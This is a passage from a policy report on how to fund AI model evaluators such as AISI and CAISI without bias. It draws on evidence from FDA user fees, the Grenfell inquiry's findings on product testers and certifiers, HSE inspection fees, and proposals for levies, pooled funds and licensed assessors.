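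The letter also criticises the MHRA's chief executive, June Raine, for saying in 2022 that the agency had moved from "the watchdog to the enabler". The remark is awkward for a regulator that gets most of its money from industry, but neither that nor the fee shares show that the MHRA has approved a drug it should have refused.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

If the fees made the FDA hurry, the drugs it rushed might have been less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by comparing drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American label.

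In the original paper, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA then found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

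Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings can change the result a lot. The correction reduced the problem rate near a deadline from almost five times the rate for other drugs to three times.

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with a larger study. They first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review.

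For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and the peak moved with the deadline when it changed to ten. This pattern is hard to explain except by the deadlines.

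The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. They adjusted for the disease, whether the drug had priority, how many drugs for the same disease already existed and how many drugs the company had previously got approved. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more than three times the odds of a new black box warning and almost seven times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the second estimate is especially uncertain.

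Their explanation is that deadlines leave too little time for the last stage of a review, when officials discuss a drug's risks with outside advisers and decide what the label should say about them. If so, with more time officials might sometimes have approved the same drug with the right warning on its label from the start, rather than keeping it off the market.

Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had criticised the 2008 study, also challenged this one in *Time Enough for Safety*, written with Schick and Lanthier. They argue that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Because their criticism concerns safety and not the timing of approvals, the evidence that deadlines made the FDA bunch its decisions is much stronger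 than the evidence that this harmed patients.

### Faster reviews and side effects

Other researchers have compared fast reviews with slow ones, whether or not the reviews ended near a deadline. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) covers 310 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Within two years of approval, doctors, patients and others reported almost 97,000 serious reactions to these drugs, including about 17,800 deaths.

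AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions* summarises a study by Olson, in which a review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths. Olson adjusted for how widely people used each drug, patients' age and health, and how novel the drug was. But urgently needed drugs may get fast reviews and also be riskier in ways these measures miss.

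Grabowski and Wang asked nearly the same question about drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found no link between review time and serious reactions. They found more reactions to novel drugs, and to drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch elsewhere. When a drug has been on sale abroad for a year or two, American officials can learn from patients there about side effects too rare to appear in trials. A regulator that goes from approving drugs last to approving them first loses this information, however carefully it reviews the evidence it has.

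The studies may disagree because Olson's sample included more drugs from before the Act, when reviews were slowest, and so offered a sharper contrast between slow and fast reviews. Both studies also relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, which leave out many reactions, and publicity about a drug may prompt people to report more. Neither result is strong enough to settle the matter.

### Lives saved by earlier access

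Faster reviews could have been worthwhile even if they allowed some additional harm, because patients also got useful drugs earlier. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues proposed a way to weigh that benefit against the harm. Their working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimated that earlier access under the Act's first two versions saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

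To estimate the harm, they counted the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted in the same period and that later came off the market for safety reasons. The total was about 56,000 years. They called this an extreme upper bound, because some of these drugs would presumably have been approved and done harm under slower reviews too. By these figures, the gains were at least three times as large as the losses.

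The "extreme upper bound" on harm could be too low, because it depends on how many deaths researchers attribute to each drug. If one popular medicine killed 10,000 people who would each have lived another 15 years, the loss would be 150,000 years of life, almost three times the bound. Vioxx, a widely used painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of heart attacks, shows that this is a realistic worry. The benefits are also uncertain, because Philipson and colleagues inferred them from sales and approval dates and did not follow patients.

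### Was it the money, the deadlines or the negotiations?

Like the audit experiment in Gujarat, the Act changed several things at once. It gave the FDA more money, made the agency dependent on the companies that paid it, and attached deadlines to the money. Because the law expires every five years, the industry also takes part in regular talks about how the FDA should work. A government could adopt any one of these changes without the others, so it matters which of them caused the effects.

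More money should make reviews safer if nothing else changes. Grabowski and Wang describe a trade-off between time and risk. Cutting a review from 30 months to 15 with the same staff would probably increase the risk of missing a problem, but a larger staff might find as many problems in 15 months as the old one had in 30. Employment at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although not all of this growth was due to the fees.

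Olson's study contains the most direct evidence on the effect of the fees themselves. After she accounted for review speed, whether the FDA had reviewed a drug under the fee system made little difference to the number of adverse reactions. The harm she found therefore seems to have come from faster reviews rather than general leniency towards companies that pay fees. However, this is only one study, and it cannot rule out subtler effects of dependence on fees that would not appear in reports of side effects.

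Regulators can have deadlines without fees. In 1988, Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to reassess 700 pesticide ingredients within ten years, and it added fees and more deadlines later. But the drug law put the FDA's budget at risk if the agency was late. Carpenter and colleagues note that anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency could soon lose money over it, whereas the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. This gives managers a reason to put the schedule first.

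Nobody has measured the effect of the negotiations in a similar way, but the industry clearly has a say in what the fees pay for. In the 1990s the fees paid for faster reviews but not for monitoring drugs after approval, when rare side effects usually come to light. Grabowski and Wang suggested spending some of the fees on drug safety. The industry wanted speed, but patient groups had also campaigned for it, and Congress wrote it into law.

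Expiry dates strengthen the industry's position. If the FDA and the companies failed to agree and Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose much of its funding for drug reviews. The Chamber warns that this would slow reviews and delay treatments. The law partly protects the public share of the budget, because fees may add to, but not replace, the money Congress provides.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

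The FDA's record is a poor guide to how a fee would affect AISI or CAISI today. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so it has to apply and pay even if it resented the agency's last decision. The industry can collectively put pressure on the FDA when the fee law comes up for renewal, but a single company cannot take its business and its fees elsewhere. An AI developer can, because testing is voluntary. Thirty years of drug fees provide almost no evidence of how great the risk of losing a developer is.

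In another way, the FDA is under more pressure than AISI. A refusal can destroy the value of a drug after a decade of work, while an unfavourable report from AISI does not stop a release. Drug companies therefore have much more to gain from a lenient decision than AI developers do from a lenient report.

Drug companies also gain more from a quick review than AI developers do. Each month of review uses up part of a drug's patent without any sales, which is why companies were willing to pay for deadlines. A developer that can release its model whenever it likes has no similar reason to pay for a faster test. The danger in AI testing is that the test ends early, not that an official rushes an approval.

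The FDA judges drugs against legal standards of safety and effectiveness, and companies must support their applications with controlled trials. AISI has few agreed standards to apply, so leniency would be harder to spot. Researchers could study the FDA's mistakes only because the agency keeps dated records of approvals, warnings and withdrawals. Nobody keeps an equivalent record for AI evaluations, so if fees began to bias them, the bias might take even longer to detect.

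The FDA was cautious long before it charged fees because it feared approving a dangerous drug, and that fear probably still limits companies' influence over it. AISI could avoid blame for missing a problem more easily than the FDA could, because developers decide whether to release their models.

The comparison would become much closer if governments made approval compulsory, as some of the American proposals described earlier would. Developers could no longer withdraw from testing, and every week of it would delay their sales. They would have the same reason as drug companies to offer money for faster decisions, and probably a stronger one. The FDA's six-month deadline for priority drugs would be too slow for companies that release a new model every few months, so they would press for deadlines measured in weeks. If fees depended on meeting those deadlines, testers would have to choose between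 finishing an investigation and protecting their budget. Carpenter and colleagues think the same choice damaged the FDA's reviews.

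## What happened when other public bodies came to live on fees?

Studies of the FDA mainly examine whether its fees led to hasty approvals. British bodies that charged for testing, inspection or advice had other problems. After the Grenfell Tower fire, a public inquiry found that construction testers and certifiers had been too accommodating to the manufacturers who paid them. The Health and Safety Executive, which charges firms when it finds that they have broken the law, faced suspicion that it might find too many faults. The information-security arm of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, charged other departments for advice, and they bought too little of it.

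### The Building Research Establishment

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread mainly through the cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene plastic between two thin sheets of aluminium. The foam insulation behind them also contributed. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how such products came to be sold.

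The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government agency until ministers privatised it in 1997. It then worked under commercial contracts, testing products for manufacturers and doing research for the government. For many years before the Grenfell Tower fire, BRE was the only organisation in Britain that could carry out the large-scale test for cladding, in which testers build a complete wall system and set fire to it. BRE had also developed the test and published the criteria for passing it.

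In December 2007 a wall that included K15, a foam insulation made by Kingspan, badly failed this test. BRE staff told Kingspan privately that the foam had been fully involved in the fire and had kept burning after the original flame was out. Kingspan did not want this in the report, and BRE agreed to write only that the system as a whole had not met the criteria. The report was accurate, but a reader could not tell from it that the insulation was a problem.

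BRE also helped customers do better in its tests. Celotex, another insulation company, failed a test in February 2014, and the inquiry found that the manager of BRE's test hall advised the company on how to improve its wall before it tried again in May. For the second test Celotex added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, and neither of BRE's reports mentioned them. The manager denied giving the advice, but the inquiry did not believe him and also found that he knew about the boards. BRE had never trained him in independence or told him what kind of advice was forbidden, and the inquiry said he "did not know where to draw the line".

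A monopoly may not be enough to keep a public evaluation body objective. For most of this period, a manufacturer that disliked BRE's large-scale tests had nowhere else in Britain to get its wall tested, yet BRE's staff still tried to accommodate their customers. They worked closely with the same companies for years, and the inquiry thought that this familiarity had undermined their objectivity.

Privatisation does not explain all of BRE's failings, though. Some were due to carelessness. Its staff did not properly check that the wall on the test rig matched the drawings, and sometimes the drawings arrived after the test. Other failings were older than its commercial contracts. BRE had known since a fire in 1991, when it was still a government agency, that small-scale tests were a poor guide to how cladding would burn on a real building. The inquiry found no sign that BRE had passed this on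 to the department responsible for building regulations.

### When the government was the customer

Selling services to the government also affected BRE's work, because as a contractor it no longer thought it had a duty to give the government robust, independent advice. The department made this worse by telling BRE not to volunteer advice on policy and to stick to what its contracts described.

In 2001, under one of these contracts, BRE tested a wall with the same general type of panel that later burned at Grenfell. The results were striking, but BRE's report did not clearly explain the danger. The department did not publish the results or warn the industry, and it had no fire scientists of its own who could have noticed what BRE left out.

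A public evaluation body that depended on contracts from other departments could develop the same habit. If a ministry paid AISI only to test a model's cyber skills, and the testers noticed something worrying about biology, nobody would have paid them to follow it up. An appropriation for general research makes it easier to pursue work nobody ordered.

The department itself was funded by taxpayers and did not depend on fees from manufacturers, but it still failed to act on what it knew. According to the inquiry, ministers' enthusiasm for deregulation so dominated the department's thinking in later years that officials delayed or ignored even matters of life and death.

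### Certificates that manufacturers helped to write

Builders often rely on certificates that summarise what a product can safely do, without reading the test reports. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) sells these certificates to manufacturers. In 2008 it issued one for Kingspan's K15 foam without assessing how the foam was made or how it behaved in a fire. The BBA gave K15 a fire rating for which no test data existed. At Kingspan's suggestion, it also advised designers in the certificate to consult Kingspan before using the foam on buildings over 18 metres tall, which in effect let the manufacturer approve its own product.

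In July 2013, the BBA issued a revised certificate that wrongly stated that Kingspan's K15 met the official guidance on insulation for tall buildings. The guidance called for materials that barely burn, and K15 did not qualify. Until December 2013, the BBA accepted Kingspan's wording about fire without checking it.

The BBA had also certified the panels that later went on Grenfell Tower. Its contract required Arconic, the panels' manufacturer, to hand over information when asked. Arconic ignored this requirement, and the BBA did nothing about it. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry attributed the BBA's inaction to "an ingrained willingness to cultivate customers", especially valuable ones. The case is relevant to AISI and CAISI because a right to see a developer's records is of little use if the evaluator is afraid to insist on it.

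The inquiry thought the underlying problem was a conflict between the BBA's need to attract customers and its need to investigate their products rigorously. But it also found that for some years nobody at the BBA had real expertise in fire, and that dishonest manufacturers had deceived the BBA. Better-trained assessors might have caught the errors even if the BBA had kept charging manufacturers.

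Local Authority Building Control, whose members are local councils, did no better. It issued misleading certificates for K15 and Celotex's insulation. It adopted the manufacturers' own wording, ignored several warnings about K15, and gave the initial assessments to council officers who did not know enough about the products. Public ownership evidently did not stop a certifier from treating manufacturers as customers it had to satisfy.

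### The approver that knew

Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the National House Building Council (NHBC), which checked building plans against the regulations in competition with council inspectors. By November 2013 its senior technical staff knew that K15 could burn, that only one wall design containing it had passed the large-scale test, and that the builders whose plans they were approving used different designs. One surveyor warned colleagues that refusing K15 would cause a major problem with customers.

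NHBC went on accepting K15. Its witnesses at first denied that customers had influenced this, but one of the managers involved eventually admitted that customers' likely reaction had been a reason. Another explained that NHBC had questioned the point of refusing K15 if council inspectors would probably approve it anyway. That manager was describing first-hand the same response to competition seen at New York's emissions-testing stations, which became more lenient when they had competitors nearby.

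NHBC tightened its policy in 2015. In July 2016, it published a note that let builders use several common types of wall, including some with K15, without a separate fire safety assessment. It withdrew the note two weeks after the Grenfell fire. NHBC was not directly involved in the tower's refurbishment, but the inquiry saw an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commerce in its conduct.

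The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses organisations that test and certify products, including BRE and the BBA. Between 2008 and 2016 its assessors watched only one of BRE's large-scale cladding tests. In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced the report with a milder one without consulting the assessor, then withdrew that too and left the criticisms for the next routine assessment. He also led that assessment and made numerous adverse findings. Accreditation is voluntary, and UKAS can do little about a bad laboratory beyond suspending or withdrawing its accreditation.

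### Should the regulator do the testing?

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would assess products itself and issue certificates. The inquiry expected these certificates to become the most important in the market. The recommendation did not specify who would pay for them, so this public regulator could still have charged manufacturers.

The UK government's formal response to the inquiry, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (February 2025), accepts the idea of a single regulator but refuses to let it test or certify products, because this "would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator". Inside Housing explained that the same body would both test products and judge whether the testing was good enough.

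The inquiry wanted to stop certifiers from pleasing manufacturers, while the government wanted to stop a regulator from checking its own work. The government's concern would apply even to a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers, and the inquiry's would apply even to a private laboratory under strict supervision. The Construction Index called the government's decision a reprieve for BRE and the BBA.

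The government has instead proposed tighter control of private testers. Under MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), published in February, every organisation that assesses construction products would need a licence from the national regulator, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. In the white paper, the government also aims to address a lack of public testing capacity, so ministers have not ruled out a bigger role for the state. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, notes that public testing would need an Act of Parliament, for which there is no firm date. In September, officials were still considering the consultation responses, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026).

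The government's objection does not currently apply to AISI, because AISI neither writes binding rules nor supervises other evaluators. It would apply to CAISI if Congress let the centre both test models and license private assessors who do similar work. The objection also supports the Commons committee's proposal to leave AISI as it is and create a separate AI regulator.

### A fee for being at fault

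The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects British workplaces. Since 2012 it has been able to charge a firm by the hour for an inspector's time if the inspector finds a breach of the law serious enough to put in writing. This charge is called Fee for Intervention. Firms that the inspector finds to be following the law pay nothing.

According to the law firm article republished by Mondaq, the government introduced the fee to reduce the cost to the public, encourage firms to fix problems quickly, and stop dangerous firms from undercutting safer ones. The argument that those who create a risk should pay to have it checked is at its most persuasive here, because only firms that have broken the law receive a bill.

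But many breaches are a matter of judgement. Suppose an inspector finds a slightly worn guard on a machine. She could just tell the manager to replace it, or she could decide that the wear is a serious breach, write a letter and start charging. Her employer keeps the money, and her managers know how much each team has brought in.

Martin Temple raised this problem in his official review of the HSE, the *Triennial Review Report* (2014). Ministers had not asked him to look at the fee, but HSM's *Fee for intervention comes under fire again* (2014) reports that he felt compelled to because so many people complained about it. JAD Consulting's *HSE's Fee for Intervention* (2014) quotes his concern that inspectors' decisions would "be, or be seen to be, skewed by the need to raise income".

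He objected to letting the HSE depend on income from the fee, but not in principle to charging firms that break the law. He wanted the government to phase the fee out unless it could either separate the money from the HSE's funding or show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

Temple was not neutral, because he chaired EEF, a trade body for manufacturers, which are among the firms that pay the fee. But Prospect, a trade union that welcomed the review's praise for HSE staff, had the same concern. Construction Management quotes the union's deputy general secretary objecting that the fee linked the regulator's funding to its income from "fines". The union had no obvious interest in saving employers money, so the concern is harder to dismiss as employers' self-interest.

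The early figures do not suggest that inspectors were billing firms recklessly. In its first year the fee raised just over £5.5 million, about 15% of the roughly £37 million a year that the government had projected it would eventually bring in. This is weak evidence of restraint, because new schemes often start slowly. If the HSE had planned its budget around the larger figure, the shortfall could also have increased the pressure on inspectors later.

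In June 2014 the government promised to review the fee (SHP's *Government responds to Martin Temple's review of HSE*, 2014). By September a separate independent panel had finished its work, and the minister, Mark Harper, was considering its recommendations (UK Parliament's *Health and Safety Executive*, 2014).

Temple's review showed that people doubted the HSE's impartiality, but it did not show that inspectors had changed their decisions. Testing whether they had would require something like the experiment in Gujarat. For example, researchers could ask inspectors who cannot charge to visit a random sample of the same workplaces and see whether they find as many serious breaches. The doubt matters even without such evidence, because a firm that suspects an inspector of looking for income may stop asking for her advice or showing her its problems.

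### GCHQ's unsold advice

CESG was the part of GCHQ that helped the rest of government protect its information. Its customers included departments, the armed forces, the NHS, the police and private companies that ran important infrastructure. It charged them fees set to recover its costs.

In 2009–10 departments bought too little from CESG to cover its budget, leaving it £3.6 million short. Information Age reported that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was disappointed that departments had not invested in CESG's services. GCHQ's director, Iain Lobban, told the committee that he was very disappointed too.

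Six years later, CESG (2016) announced that it intended to stop recovering the full cost of its advice to government customers. It had similar plans for its evaluations of high-grade security products for government use, according to UKAuthority's *Information security agency plans to reform charging regime*. CESG said it was doing this to focus better on national security priorities. At the time, the government was setting up a new national cyber centre at GCHQ.

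The evidence is too limited to establish that the price deterred departments. They may have had too little money for security of any kind, or may not have seen the need. CESG also did not give the earlier shortfall as its reason for changing the charges. But the case shows that an expert public body can fail to cover its costs even when its customers are other parts of the same government.

CAISI could face the same problem if it followed IFP's suggestion and sold evaluations to other federal agencies. Each agency would compare the price with the benefit to its own budget, so an evaluation that protects the whole country might not be worth the price to any one of them.

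### Why harshness and leniency would not cancel out

Fees can bias a public body toward leniency or severity, depending on which event produces income and whether the payer can leave. BRE and the BBA earned money when manufacturers came back, which gave them reason to be lenient. The HSE had reason to be severe, because it earned money when inspectors found fault and firms could not turn the inspectors away.

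If warnings brought in money for an AI evaluator, officials who knew this would start to discount them, including the ones that mattered, and developers would have a reason to hide weaknesses from testers. Being too harsh could therefore be dangerous too, even if a needless warning does less harm than a missed danger.

Suppose AISI tested models for free but charged the developer £100,000 for a follow-up investigation whenever it found a serious weakness. Of ten models it tested, three clearly had a serious weakness, four clearly did not, and three were borderline. AISI would earn £300,000 if it cleared the borderline models and £600,000 if it found a serious weakness in each of them.

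AISI would also need the developers to keep supplying models, which would push it towards leniency. The two pressures would probably affect different companies instead of balancing each other. AISI would risk little by being harsh with a small developer that needs a government report to win customers. It would have more reason to go easy on a leading developer whose next model it badly wants to test. The reports might look fair on average even though those on the most capable models were too mild.

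The European AI Office can reclaim its costs from companies that break the rules, so its incentives will be closer to the HSE's than to BRE's.

### Failures get inquiries

The Grenfell inquiry could demand documents and question witnesses, which allowed it to reconstruct private conversations between testers and manufacturers. Investigators rarely examine a laboratory this closely unless a product it tested has been involved in a disaster. There is therefore much less evidence about public bodies that charge fees and do their work well, and judging fees only from inquiries would make them seem more harmful than they are.

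Even the inquiry examined the BBA's certificates for only two products, both connected with its investigation of the fire. It concluded that the BBA had probably mishandled other certificates too, which is reasonable given how deep the problems went. But because the two cases were chosen for being bad, they can't be used to estimate whether the BBA got 1% of its certificates wrong or half of them.

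None of these British bodies both charges fees and has a demonstrably good record. The best evidence that paid assessors can resist pressure is still the study of American auditors' warnings about struggling clients, but those auditors worked for private firms.

A lack of scandal does not prove that a public body has a good record. If nobody complains about the instruments that NIST calibrates for a fee, the calibrations may be excellent, or nobody may have checked them. A second laboratory can at least check a calibration by measuring the same instrument. If an AI evaluator charged fees, outsiders would need to repeat a sample of its tests before anyone could treat years without scandal as evidence of honesty.

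## Which funding designs keep the payer away from the result?

A payment does the most damage when the payer can also choose the tester, shorten the work, suppress the report or hire someone else next time. A funding design can take these decisions away from developers even if they still supply the money. In theory, a compulsory fund that chooses and pays the testers does this best, but nobody has built one for AI. Every design also leaves somebody able to pressure the testers.

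### Six decisions to take away from the payer

The payer should not control:

- the choice of assessor, because it could look for a lenient one;
- the price, because it could push it below the cost of careful work;
- the scope, which includes how long the test lasts;
- access to the model, its safeguards and the company's records;
- publication of the report;
- renewal, meaning whether the assessor gets more work or money afterwards.

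Changing the source of the money does nothing about access, so a design also needs a rule that makes the developer open its doors.

The table applies this test to six designs. "Yes" means that the payer can control the decision.

| Design, and who pays | Assessor | Price | Scope | Access | Publication | Renewal | Main problem left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only (government) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Political pressure, and developers can refuse access |
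| Fixed fee per evaluation (developer) | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | The developer can stay away next time |
| Compulsory levy for a public evaluator (developers) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Developers can still refuse access |
| Compulsory pooled fund (developers) | No | No | No | No | No | No | Somebody has to build and supervise the fund |
| Licensed assessor whom the developer hires (developer) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | The developer can shop for leniency |
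| Standards body without government oversight (developers) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | The companies write their own rules |

The first three rows assume that testing stays voluntary. The pooled fund is the version proposed in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), in which an arbitrator can order a developer to give access. The last row is partly a guess, because the companies planning such a body have not settled its rules.

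### Governments are payers too

An evaluator funded by appropriation takes no money from developers, but the government becomes the payer. That exposes the evaluator to the kind of political pressure that critics fear at CAISI.

The Federation of American Scientists expects federal agencies to become less independent, citing two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The federation therefore wants private auditors, rather than a federal agency, to examine AI models under federal supervision.

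The supervisor would still be a federal body, so a president could pressure it too, but would have less direct control over the result. Influencing which auditors get accreditation is slower and more visible than telling a government tester to change a paragraph.

### A fixed fee or a levy

A published price stops developers from haggling, and if it covers a standard set of tests, nobody can buy a cheaper, shorter version. If the developer pays before testing starts, the evaluator already has the money when it writes the report. But the evaluator still depends on the developer for next year's fee, and that dependence caused the problem in the earlier example of five developers paying £6 million each. A fixed fee therefore suits compulsory testing better than voluntary testing.

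A levy like New York's solves the problem of renewal because the developer owes the money whatever the evaluator finds. The American audit system has used one for more than twenty years. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that sets auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and punishes bad auditors. Listed companies and broker-dealers, which trade investments, pay for it through a compulsory "accounting support fee". Kalkar and colleagues explain that a company that fails to pay can face legal action, and that the SEC, the markets regulator, oversees the budget and the fees.

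Listed companies pay the fee in proportion to their market value, so a company with 1% of the payers' combined value owes about 1% of their share. It cannot reduce this amount by complaining about an inspection. The board also has little financial reason to be harsh, because the law requires the fines it collects to fund accounting scholarships, whereas the Health and Safety Executive could keep what it charged firms at fault.

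The PCAOB model only partly addresses conflicts of interest, because its levy funds the overseer and not the auditors. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, as Enron did. If a government copied the model for AI, the body that checked the assessors would have secure funding, but the assessors would still depend on the developers who hire them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper favours private auditors partly because governments alone may not have enough expertise or move fast enough. It recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The 2026 proposal leaves open how to pay auditors so that they depend less on their clients, and it calls for urgent work on payment models that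 would do this.

A levy can also pay the testers directly. A government could give the proceeds to AISI or CAISI and keep the developers out of every decision except those about access to their models. The developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy. In America, the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, so a public authority rather than the payers has the final say over the money. An AI levy would need a similar arrangement.

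### Funds that choose the assessor

A pooled fund collects money from many developers and uses it to hire assessors. Each developer pays for testing in general, and somebody else decides who tests its model.

Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Companies would pay it 0.05% of their AI capital spending each year, which is about $9.5 million for a company that spent $19 billion and $50 million for one that spent $100 billion. The fund would select and pay the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

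The plan's main weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to bring in the first members and supply the first money. A developer that disliked the fund's assessors could stop contributing and so reduce the fund's income, without hiring or dismissing anyone.

The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes has a similar problem. It would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine. But the industry fee that pays for this is opt-in, so neutral assignment would protect results only among companies that agree to it, and companies have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

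Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their design is also the most detailed, and an invented evaluation shows how it would work. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that the law says an independent verification organisation (IVO) must examine:

1. The developer pays an evaluation fee into the fund in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, with a sliding scale for smaller companies.
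2. A fund administrator invites qualified IVOs to bid. Each bid is a plan that sets out the questions, the methods and the access it would need.
3. A committee rejects the bids that are technically weak and compares the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
4. The developer can object to the chosen IVO if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. It cannot ask for a different one because it expects a kinder report.
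5. If the developer refuses to show the IVO something, an arbitrator decides whether it must.
6. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment.

The administrator never needs to see the findings. It pays if certified evaluators did the work and followed the plan, or documented and justified any changes. An IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more failures. This removes both the reason to be lenient that affected BRE and the reason to be severe that worried critics of the Health and Safety Executive.

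Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. If the fund could pay only for the first test, any mistakes in that test would remain uncorrected.

One argument for making developers pay is that those who profit from a risk should pay for it. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers know more about the risk than anyone else but may not invest enough in finding out more. Neither argument supports letting developers choose their evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of the credit-rating market before 2008, where payers did choose, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

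The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this type of fund. False reports fell sharply when researchers assigned auditors at random and a central pool paid the auditors' fees. In the earlier example, where three of ten evaluators are lenient, random assignment would restore the 70% chance of a warning.

Kalkar's fund would differ from the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors received a flat rate, because IVOs would bid on price. If the committee always chose the cheapest acceptable plan, IVOs would learn to promise less work. To prevent this, the committee would also consider each IVO's results in earlier quality reviews. That makes sense, but it gives the committee more discretion and gives IVOs a reason to please it.

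Speed could be a bigger problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading companies. Inviting bids, choosing one and settling a dispute over access could easily take that long. A fund could save time by approving several IVOs each year and keeping them on call. But with few qualified evaluators, the same ones would repeatedly evaluate the same developers.

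The design also needs institutions that don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work, such as a fund administrator, bodies that certify individual evaluators, and others that check whether the tests are valid. Several of the paper's authors work in independent AI evaluation, which would gain from compulsory funding. Their argument may still be right, but legislators should hear from other people before deciding how large the fund should be.

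A fund can also combine government and industry money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. A similar fund could pay private IVOs for ordinary tests and give AISI or CAISI a grant for tests that need secret information.

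### Licensed assessors whom developers hire

American lawmakers have shown more interest in licensing private assessors than in changing who pays them. Kalkar and colleagues list several laws from 2026:

- California's SB 813 lets organisations earn official status as IVOs by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to use them.
- Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit.
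- Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies.

A licence requirement can keep out assessors who lack skills or own shares in the developer, but it does much less to control which of the remaining assessors a developer picks. All ten evaluators in the earlier example could deserve a licence, including the three lenient ones, and a developer that hired its own assessor could still choose a lenient one.

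Connecticut's reward for passing may make this worse. A company facing lawsuits would value a favourable assessment more and have a stronger reason to look for an IVO that would provide one. Illinois solves a different problem by making audits unavoidable for developers. But if developers can change auditors every year, each auditor still risks losing a client. A ban on financial ties also cannot easily cover an audit fee that the developer pays.

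Developers are already choosing assessors without waiting for licences. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI promises them "deep access", including to source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, which could be more than AISI gets. But OpenAI selected the four and set out what each would examine. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

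Six companies agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. An independent committee of each company's board should also meet by the end of January 2027 to review whether the company has complied. The companies will choose their own auditors, so the accord repeats the arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues blame for the failure of credit ratings. They think the arrangement could undermine independent verification before it has properly started.

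### An industry body without a supervisor

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for advanced AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Under his plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing models in the United States once the process had proved effective.

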